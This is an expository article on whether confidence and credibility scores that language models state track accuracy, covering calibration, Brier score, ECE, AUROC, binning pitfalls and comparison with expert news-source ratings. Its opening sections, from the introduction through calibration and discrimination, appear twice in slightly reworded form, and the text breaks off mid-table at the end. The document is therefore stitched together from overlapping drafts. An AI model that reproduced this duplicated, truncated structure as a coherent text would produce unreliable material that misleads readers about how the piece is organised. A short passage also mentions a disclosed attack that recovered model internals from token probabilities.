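# Confidence and credibility scores stated by language models: whether they track accuracy and how they differ between groups

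## What the number refers to

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will give a number for its confidence in an answer or the credibility of a source if a user asks for one. A user might ask, "What is the capital of Australia? Give your answer and the probability that your answer is correct," and the model might reply "Canberra, 85%". Another user might ask it to rate the credibility of a newspaper's website from 0 to 1 and get "0.7". People use these numbers to decide which answers to check by hand, which claims to flag and which news sites to trust.

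The 85% is a *stated confidence*, a number the model writes in its output for the probability that its own answer is correct. Research papers mostly call it verbalised confidence. The 0.7 is a *credibility score*, a number the model writes for how trustworthy a source, text or claim is, on a scale set by the prompt. The two numbers look alike, but it takes quite different evidence to show that each is wrong.

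### Four meanings of one score

A score can refer to the chance that the model's own answer is right. Showing that such scores are wrong takes an answer key and many answers. If a model gives 85% to one answer and it is false, that is little evidence against the score, because a 15% chance of error remained. If it gives 85% to a thousand answers and only 600 are right, the scores are too high. Some researchers ask the model whether it can answer a question before it tries, and its reply may not match what it then does. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question, it replied that it did not.

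A score can also refer to the chance that a given claim is true, whoever made it, as when a model is asked how likely it is that antibiotics cure influenza. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on which model is asked. A model's own answer is also a claim that can be true or false, but authorship still affects the score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that chat models give an answer markedly higher confidence when the prompt presents it as the model's own than when it comes from the user.

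The trustworthiness of a source is harder to define. A newspaper publishes thousands of claims along with opinion, pictures and headlines, so no single event can show whether a score of 0.7 is right. The score means that the source is right 70% of the time only if the prompt defined the scale as the share of accurate articles. In that case, someone could check the score against a sample of articles. Without such a definition, researchers can only compare the score with other people's ratings, and a mismatch does not show which rating is wrong.

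Finally, a score can rate how strongly a text shows a trait. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) covers tasks in which models rate texts for politeness, formality, humour or the quality of an argument. A politeness score of 0.7 means "fairly polite", not a 70% chance that the text is polite. Comparing the score with the average rating from human readers can show that it is wrong. A model can also state its confidence in the rating, so one reply may contain two numbers with different meanings.

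Only the chance that an answer is right and the chance that a claim is true are probabilities of an event that someone can check. It is easy to treat a score with another meaning as one of these probabilities. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) divided GPT-4's raw score for a statement by 100 and used the result as a probability. Dividing by 100 puts the score between 0 and 1 but does not make it a probability. The paper did warn that unadjusted probabilities from such systems are often overconfident, and it applied a statistical correction fitted on labelled examples.

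### How a chat model writes, and what token confidence is

A chat model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out the procedure. For every token i in its vocabulary the model computes a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

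P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. T is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Lowering it concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and raising it spreads the probability out. The model produces the digits of a stated confidence such as "85%" in the same way as any other word, and nothing in the procedure ties them to how often its answers are right.

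*Token confidence* is a score computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. For a one-token answer, it is that token's probability. For a longer answer, it is the product of the successive tokens' probabilities, often adjusted for length because each extra token makes the product smaller. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) describe a weakness of this score in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*: it measures uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" compete for probability, so each may score low even when the model hardly ever names another city.

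Many commercial services do not show these probabilities to their users. Chauvin and colleagues tested the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and 23% returned any probabilities, for between 5 and 20 candidate tokens at each step. Several leading companies now offer less than that. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the request for token probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* had presented the feature as a way to build more reliable applications. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why newer models did not return the probabilities, and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists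 the request for token probabilities as ignored when software written for OpenAI's interface runs on Claude. According to the survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), some DeepSeek models still return probabilities for up to 20 candidates, and some of Alibaba's Qwen models for up to 5.

Commercial secrecy is one reason for caution about exposing token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work that used these probabilities to recover hidden prompts and details of a model's internal design. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack of this kind, and OpenAI changed its interface to block it after the researchers disclosed it to the company. Users of these closed models often can't see token probabilities, so the easiest confidence score to get is the number the model writes.

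### Calibration and discrimination

How good a set of probabilities is depends on two properties. *Calibration* is agreement between score and frequency, and *discrimination* is the ability of scores to rank the cases that happen above the cases that don't. In a town where rain falls on 30 days out of 100, Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. Her calibration is perfect, because it rained on 30% of the days she gave 30%, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben forecasts 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry one. His discrimination is perfect, but his calibration is terrible, because it always rained after he forecast 60% and never after he forecast 50%. Clara forecasts 90% on 20 days, of which 18 turn out wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 turn out wet. Her calibration is perfect, and her forecasts also separate most of the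 wet days from the dry ones.

A language model's stated confidence is about whether its answer is right, as a forecaster's is about whether it will rain. A model is *overconfident* when its average stated confidence exceeds the share of answers it gets right, and *underconfident* when the average falls short. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard ranking as less useful in practice than calibration, because good ranking doesn't show whether the numbers themselves mean anything. That seems too general to me, given the many ways people use scores.

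## What the number refers to

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attach a number to a piece of text if a user asks. A user might type "What is the capital of Australia? Give your answer and the probability that it is correct", and the model might reply "Canberra, 85%". Another user might ask it to rate a newspaper's website for credibility from 0 to 1 and get "0.7". People use such numbers to decide which answers to check by hand, which claims to flag and which news sites to trust.

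The 85% is a *stated confidence*, a number the model writes for the probability that its own answer is correct. Research papers mostly call it verbalised confidence. The 0.7 is a *credibility score*, a number the model writes for how trustworthy a source, text or claim is, on a scale set by the prompt. The two look alike, but it takes different evidence to show that each is wrong.

### Four meanings of one score

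A score can refer to the chance that the model's own answer is right. Testing such a score against an answer key takes many answers. One false answer given with 85% confidence is only weak evidence that the score was wrong, because things with a 15% chance do happen. If the model attaches 85% to a thousand answers and only 600 are right, the scores are too high. Some researchers ask the model whether it can answer a question before it has tried, and its reply may not match what it then does. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal. When "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question, it replied that it did not.

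A score can also refer to the chance that a given claim is true, whoever made it, as in "Antibiotics cure influenza. How likely is it that this is true?" The correct answer is the same whichever model is asked. A model's own answer is also a claim that can be true or false, but authorship still affects the score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that chat models give an answer markedly higher confidence when the prompt presents it as the model's own than when it comes from the user.

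The trustworthiness of a source is harder to define. A newspaper publishes thousands of claims along with opinion, pictures and headlines, so no single event makes a score of 0.7 right or wrong. The score means that 70% of the newspaper's articles are accurate only if the prompt defined the scale that way, in which case someone could check it by counting the accurate articles in a sample. Without such a definition, the score can only be compared with other people's ratings, and a mismatch does not show which rating is wrong.

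Finally, a score can rate how strongly a text shows a quality. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) covers tasks in which models label texts for politeness, formality, humour or the quality of an argument. A politeness score of 0.7 means "fairly polite", not a 70% chance that the text is polite. Researchers can check the score against the average rating from human readers. A model can also give a separate number for its confidence in the rating.

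Only the chance that an answer is right and the chance that a claim is true are probabilities of an event that someone can check. Other scores are easy to mistake for probabilities. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) divided GPT-4's raw score by 100 and used the result as a probability. Dividing by 100 puts the score between 0 and 1 but does not make it a probability. The paper warned that unadjusted probabilities from such systems are often overconfident, and it used a statistical correction based on labelled examples.

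### How a chat model writes, and what token confidence is

A chat model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out the procedure. For every token i in its vocabulary the model computes a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

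P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. The lower it is, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely token. The model produces the "85%" in a stated confidence in the same way as any other text, and nothing in this procedure ties the number to how often the model's answers are right.

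*Token confidence* is a score computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. For a one-token answer, it is that token's probability. For a longer answer, it is the product of the tokens' probabilities, often adjusted for length because each extra token makes the product smaller. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out a weakness in these probabilities, which is that they apply to one wording of a claim when the claim can be worded in many ways. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" compete for probability, so each may score low even when the model hardly ever names another city.

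Many commercial services do not show these probabilities to their users. Chauvin and colleagues tested the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and 23% returned any probabilities, for 5 to 20 candidate tokens at each step. Several leading companies now offer little or nothing. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove requests for token probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which is not possible with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* had presented the feature as a way to build more reliable applications. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models did not return the probabilities, and was told that this was intended for the 3.X models. Software written for OpenAI's interface can also run on Claude,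 but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says requests for token probabilities are ignored there. Some services still return the probabilities. The survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gives up to 20 candidates per token and Alibaba's Qwen up to 5.

One reason for companies to restrict access to token probabilities is to protect commercial secrets. Chauvin and colleagues point to earlier work that used these probabilities to recover hidden prompts and details of a model's internal design. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack of this kind, and OpenAI changed its interface to block it after the researchers disclosed it to the company. Whatever a company's motive, users of closed models often can't see token probabilities, and the number the model writes is the easiest confidence score to get.

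### Calibration and discrimination

A set of probabilities can be good in one way and bad in another, as weather forecasts show. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Her forecasts have perfect *calibration*, which is agreement between score and frequency, because it rains on 30% of the days she gives 30%. But they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben forecasts 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry one. His forecasts have perfect *discrimination*, the ability of scores to rank cases that happen above cases that don't. But they are badly calibrated, because it always rains when he forecasts 60% and never when he forecasts 50%. Clara forecasts 90% on 20 days, of which 18 are wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 are wet. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated and also separate most of the wet days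 from the dry ones.

A language model's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is right, just as a weather forecast gives the probability of rain. A model is *overconfident* when its average stated confidence exceeds the share of answers it gets right, and *underconfident* when the average falls short. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration, because scores can rank answers well without being meaningful as probabilities. Whether ranking is enough depends on the task. It is enough for someone who has time to check only a tenth of a model's answers, but someone calculating the expected loss from errors also needs the probabilities to be accurate.

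### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. They then adapt it to the question-and-answer format, a stage that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls instruction fine-tuning. Preference training follows, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines its two steps. First, people pick which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and developers fit a *reward model* that turns these choices into a number. Developers then adjust the chat model to make preferred answers more probable and the others less so.

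Preference training changes the probabilities from which token confidence is calculated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the probabilities of Anthropic's models were badly calibrated after preference training. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests, though the researchers warned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that a temperature change could not fix. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the small model Mistral-7B. The version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated. Neither experiment tested the percentages that a chat model writes.

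Developers rarely publish calibration results. OpenAI did for GPT-4, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Two studies from 2022

Earlier research on the confidence of language models was mostly about token probabilities. Lin and colleagues wanted the model to write its confidence as a number. They measured how often OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got each sub-type right across 21 kinds of arithmetic problem that a program could generate and mark. They then trained it further on about 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's own answer (right or wrong) and a confidence equal to its success rate on that sub-type. GPT-3's correct answer to "What is 7 less than 58?" could therefore have a confidence of only 44%.

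The training problems all involved addition or subtraction. Lin and colleagues then tested the model on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. They measured the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, in percentage terms, so lower scores are better. Stated confidence scored 22.0, against 37.4 for token confidence and 34.1 for writing the same number every time. On multiplication and division it scored 15.5, about level with the constant number at 15.3 and worse than token confidence at 10.4. The result is real but limited to one model doing arithmetic after special training. Confidence labels can also work without their everyday meanings. The model did very slightly better when Lin and colleagues replaced labels such as "low" and "highest" with arbitrary first names.

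Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models can judge their own answers. They mostly used base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer trivia, arithmetic and programming problems, then showed it each question again with one of its answers and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score, which they named P(True), is the probability the model gave to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With examples, calibration was reasonable, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall.

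Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to score questions by P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output to predict the share that would be right. On new trivia questions, a question the model could usually answer scored higher than one it could not in 86% of pairs. On a story-completion task that the training had not covered, this fell to 61%, against 50% by chance. When they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, the models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's. This is some evidence that P(IK) tracks more than how hard a question is for anybody.

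"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" uses two measures, P(True), which is a token probability, and P(IK), which comes from an added component. Neither is a stated confidence, so the title does not describe how well models state their confidence. The researchers also tried training a model to write how confidently it could answer a question, in steps of 10%, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and set the approach aside.

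### What people use the scores for

The simplest use of a score is to keep the answers above some threshold and drop the rest. A system can also send low-scoring answers to a human instead of dropping them. Software agents, programs in which a model takes actions by itself, can use confidence to choose between acting, asking the user and stopping. Fact-checkers can use a score to decide which claims need attention, which is the setting of the GPT-4 misinformation study.

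Social scientists use models to label large numbers of texts, a task called annotation, and may keep only the labels with high confidence. This is risky because a model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its accuracy. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* reports that when GPT-5-mini labelled texts for dominance, one of the dimensions on which psychologists rate emotion, its stated confidence and its accuracy differed by an average of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

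Other systems display the confidence to readers, who then decide how to use it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the words that introduced it. People relied on it 96% of the time after "I am certain it's" and 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Reliance differed even between similar phrases: it was 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's".

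## Checking scores against the truth

To check a model's stated confidence, a researcher asks it questions with known answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and records the model's confidence in it. The researcher then groups answers with similar confidence and compares that confidence with the share of the group that is right. The usual measures need only the confidence and correctness of each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most standard tests of language models already supply both.

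Software usually marks the answers, and it makes mistakes. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared automatic marks with a human check on 200 answers. The two agreed on 195, and the other five were correct mathematical answers that the software had rejected over their formatting. Such errors make a model look more overconfident than it is. In annotation there may be no answer key, only labels from people who sometimes disagree. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) therefore compares a model's confidence separately with four targets: the model's own label on a second run, its label under a different task design, one person's label and the majority label. Confidence can match one target well and another badly, and even a perfect match doesn't show that the target is correct.

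### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

In total 75 answers are right, so accuracy is 0.75. Write cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, yᵢ for the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) and N for the number of answers. Overconfidence is the average difference between confidence and outcome:

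overconfidence = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.86 − 0.75 = 0.11

An average can hide errors in opposite directions. This model is overconfident at 95% and 80% but underconfident at 50%, and the 50% group pulls the average down. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) ignores direction. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of answers n(b):

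ECE = Σ_b (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

With one bin for each confidence value, the example gives

ECE = 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.13

ECE has no sign, so it can't show whether scores are too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence. A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

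### The Brier score and why it is proper

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

At 95% confidence, a right answer has a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a wrong one has a penalty of 0.95² = 0.9025. The 60 answers at 95% therefore add 48 × 0.0025 + 12 × 0.9025 = 10.95. The 80% group adds 6.60 and the 50% group adds 2.50, for a total of 20.05. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.2005. The twelve wrong answers at 95% account for more than half of the total.

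The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The proof is short. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the forecaster reports q. The expected loss is

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected loss L(q) is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p, and the second derivative is positive, so the loss is smallest there. The loss can also be written as L(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so reporting q instead of p adds (q − p)² to it.

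Plain absolute error, |q − y|, lacks this property. When p is above 0.5, its expected value, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, falls as q rises, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening would do best to report 100%.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, chose the Brier score as their main measure because it gives an incentive to report probabilities truthfully. That incentive only matters to a forecaster who is trying to get a low score. Unless its training or its prompt rewards a low Brier score, a chat model has no such reason to state its confidence accurately. The score is still a fair way to judge the result.

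### Perfect calibration without information

A second model gives the same 100 answers but always states 75% confidence. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875, which is lower, and so better, than the first model's 0.2005. Yet, like Anna's constant 30% forecast, its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a similar example. Constant scores also show that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model that could score easy questions higher than hard ones can still get a perfect ECE by stating its average accuracy for all of them.

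A decomposition from weather forecasting explains the two Brier scores. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence,

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so despite the name a low value is good. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, and it measures how well the scores sort the answers. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The first model's Brier score is 0.0175 − 0.0045 + 0.1875 = 0.2005. The second model, whose confidence is constant, has a Brier score of 0 − 0 + 0.1875 = 0.1875. The first model's confidence scores contain a little information, but its miscalibration raises its Brier score about four times as much as that information lowers it. Had it stated 80%, 70% and 60% for its three groups,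 its Brier score would have been 0.1830, better than the second model's.

The uncertainty term in the Brier score depends only on accuracy, so scores from tests of different difficulty can't be compared directly. A model that gets 95% of an easy test right can score 0.0475 by writing "95%" every time.

Ghosh and colleagues found a real case of good calibration with poor sorting. They compared confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 test items, drawn from ten combinations of model and test. The models got about 28% of them right. One signal was stated confidence, which the models chose from five verbal labels and the researchers converted to calibrated probabilities. Another was agreement among ten answers sampled from the same model. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).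 In nine of the ten combinations, the calibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.50. It stayed near the overall success rate, much like the model that always gives 75%.

### AUROC and the coverage–accuracy curve

*AUROC* measures discrimination directly. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 48 × 13 + 21 × 4 = 708 of them, and 789 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (708 + 394.5) / 1,875 = 0.588, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would average. The model that always gives 75% gets exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing 95%, 80% and 50% with 3%, 2% and 1% would not change it.

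Ties make up 42% of the pairs here, so the score depends heavily on how they are counted. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives them half credit, as above. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins. Taken literally, it would give the first model 0.378, which looks worse than chance, and the constant model 0.

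For someone who will keep some answers and discard or refer the rest, the *coverage–accuracy curve* is closer to the decision. For each threshold t,

coverage(t) = share of all answers with confidence of at least t

accuracy(t) = share of those answers that are right

Keeping only the answers with a stated confidence of 95% gives 60% coverage and 80% accuracy. Adding those at 80% confidence raises coverage to 90% and lowers accuracy to 76.7%. Keeping all the answers gives 75% accuracy. The curve has only these three points, so no threshold would select exactly 75 answers for a user who wanted that many.

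### How much a small sample can show

At 95% confidence the model got 48 of 60 right, and another 60 questions would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with a result. For a share a of n answers, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

[a + z²/(2n) ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 48 correct out of 60, the interval runs from about 68% to 88%. The stated 95% is well above that range, so the overconfidence in this group is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence about the other two groups is weak because their intervals are wide: 52% to 83% for 21 of 30, which includes the stated 80%, and 31% to 83% for 6 of 10.

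*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the simpler textbook interval, a ± z√(a(1 − a)/n), is unreliable with few answers or a success rate near 0 or 1. If all ten answers in a bin were right, it would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Narrowing the range to about five points either side of 80% takes roughly 250 answers at that one confidence level. Both formulas also assume that the answers are independent, and ten questions about one passage usually provide less information than ten about separate passages.

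Sampling error also pushes ECE upward. Each bin contributes the size of its gap, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If the example model's probabilities had been exactly right, 100 answers divided in the same way would still give an average ECE of about 0.04. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 items and 15 bins, its measured ECE was consistently well above zero. The noise in a bin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many (*Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, 2021). *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) offers an estimator of squared calibration error that corrects for this upward bias.

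A researcher can put error bars on any of these measures with a *bootstrap*, which involves drawing N answers at random from the original N, allowing repeats, recalculating the measure, and doing this thousands of times. Ghosh and colleagues preregistered a prediction about which of three confidence signals would be best calibrated. The best and worst differed in ECE by 0.007, with a bootstrap interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Because that interval includes zero, the results do not show that either was better calibrated. A bootstrap shows the spread of ECE but does not remove its upward bias.

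### Bins and tied scores

The choice of bins can change ECE even when the answers stay the same. If a researcher put the 80% and 50% groups in one bin, the example's ECE would fall from 0.13 to 0.11, because overconfidence and underconfidence would partly cancel inside the bin. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

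These swings are large because models mostly give a few round numbers. The six main models that Dai and Wang tested used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values available on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its replies. Round numbers also tend to fall on the edges of bins, so an answer at 90% is grouped with answers at 85% under one convention and with answers at 95% under another. Michael and colleagues put scores of exactly 100% in a separate bin.

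Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of items, which gave less biased estimates in their simulations. They studied image classifiers, whose scores rarely tie. If a chat model gives 95% as its confidence for half its answers, equal-sized bins have to divide identical scores arbitrarily. I would use one bin per distinct score where each score has enough answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) sensibly repeats the calculation with 10 bins, 15 bins, and a number equal to the cube root of the sample size, rounded down. If the model with the lower ECE changes with the number of bins, ECE does not show which model is better calibrated.

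Ties also limit where a user can set a threshold for rejecting labels. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used eight different confidence values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next available threshold rejected 39.7%, so a user who needed 98% accuracy would have to reject another 16% of the labels to make up the remaining 0.1 percentage points.

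Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and summarise the curve by the area under it. By convention, accuracy is 1 when everything is rejected. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected published code and found that researchers commonly use a general-purpose function that joins the points with straight lines. When scores are tied, these lines imply thresholds that don't exist. The correct curve is a staircase that stays at one accuracy until the next real threshold.

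On the 100 answers, the choice between straight lines and steps changes which model scores higher. With straight lines, the first model gets an area of 0.851 and the model that always gives 75% gets 0.875, so the uninformative scores rank higher. With steps, the areas are 0.785 and 0.750, which is the right order. Merdjanovska and colleagues saw a similar reversal across four labelling tasks. One method asked Qwen3-32B the same question four times and used the share of replies giving the most common label as its confidence. It ranked first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683.

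They also found that they could break the ties by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of using only the written score, such as "95". On the film reviews, this turned eight distinct values into 630, and rejecting 28.1% was then enough to reach 98% accuracy. The method only works with services that return token probabilities.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

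Some replies contain no usable score, since the model may refuse, answer "maybe", or break the requested format. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) calculates accuracy over all replies but calculates confidence measures only over those with a valid score, so the two results can cover different sets of questions.

Michael and colleagues dropped replies they could not parse, along with 54 in which the model hedged in words. To compare models on equal terms, they then kept only the questions that every model had answered successfully. This left 86 of the 230 questions in one set of logic questions from the US law school admission test. Those 86 may be easier, or easier to format, than the 144 that were dropped.

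ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept refusals and unparsed replies in. Their questions had four options, so they scored each such reply as a random guess with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. They argue that leaving refusals out would flatter the models that refuse most often on hard questions. That is a good reason to count them, but the substitute score isn't neutral. It hurts a model that scores 0.10 on the questions it answers and helps one that scores worse than 0.1875. If the example model had refused 20 further four-option questions, this rule would improve its Brier score from 0.2005 to about 0.198. Refusals also don't always reflect uncertainty. Most of those in *Confidence Bench* came on questions asking for a particular word from a well-known text, and most of these were about copyright.

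No single way of handling replies without a score suits every purpose, so a calibration report should at least state how many there were and how they were treated. It should also say if counting them differently changes the result.

### What can be checked for a credibility score

A newspaper's credibility score usually has no outcome to check it against, so researchers compare it with expert ratings. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) makes this comparison for nine models. The comparison leaves out any outlet a model refused to rate, and larger models refused more often.

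The common measure is *Spearman's rank correlation*, written ρ. It replaces each score with its rank. If dᵢ is the difference between the model's rank and the experts' rank for outlet i, and there are n outlets without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation between two sets of scores is 1 when their orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If experts rate five outlets 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87, the rank correlation is 1. But a platform that hid every outlet rated below 0.6 would hide three using the experts' ratings and none using the model's.

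Rank correlation measures agreement in order, but not calibration. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a model's ratings of computer code with those of one human rater on 20 pairs of samples. The rank correlation was 0.77, but the difference between the two versions of the code was 2.8 times as large in the model's ratings as in the human's. With only one human rater, there is no way to tell whose ratings were closer to the truth. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models that grade medical text, advises reading correlation separately from agreement on the actual labels.

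Experts also disagree among themselves. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 websites. Rank correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, and the researchers concluded that experts generally agree on relative quality. The scores themselves differ much more. A group of professional fact-checkers scored 80% of their sites below 0.60, while the rating company Ad Fontes Media scored 29% of its sites below that level. Part of this difference arises because the fact-checkers' list contained mostly poor sites, but ratings of the same site can also differ. Common Dreams, a US news site, got 0.75 from the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. If a model gave it 0.60, that score would match Ad Fontes Media's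 rating but be far too high by the fact-checkers' standard.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares models' scores with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It notes that those ratings are contested and centred on English-language media, and sensibly treats the correlation as evidence of alignment with one professional standard. Correlations between different experts' ratings provide a useful comparison, because a model that correlates at 0.6 with one set of ratings may be as close to it as some other experts are.

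### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Example model | Always 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the scores too high or too low on average? | Overconfidence | 0.11 | 0 |
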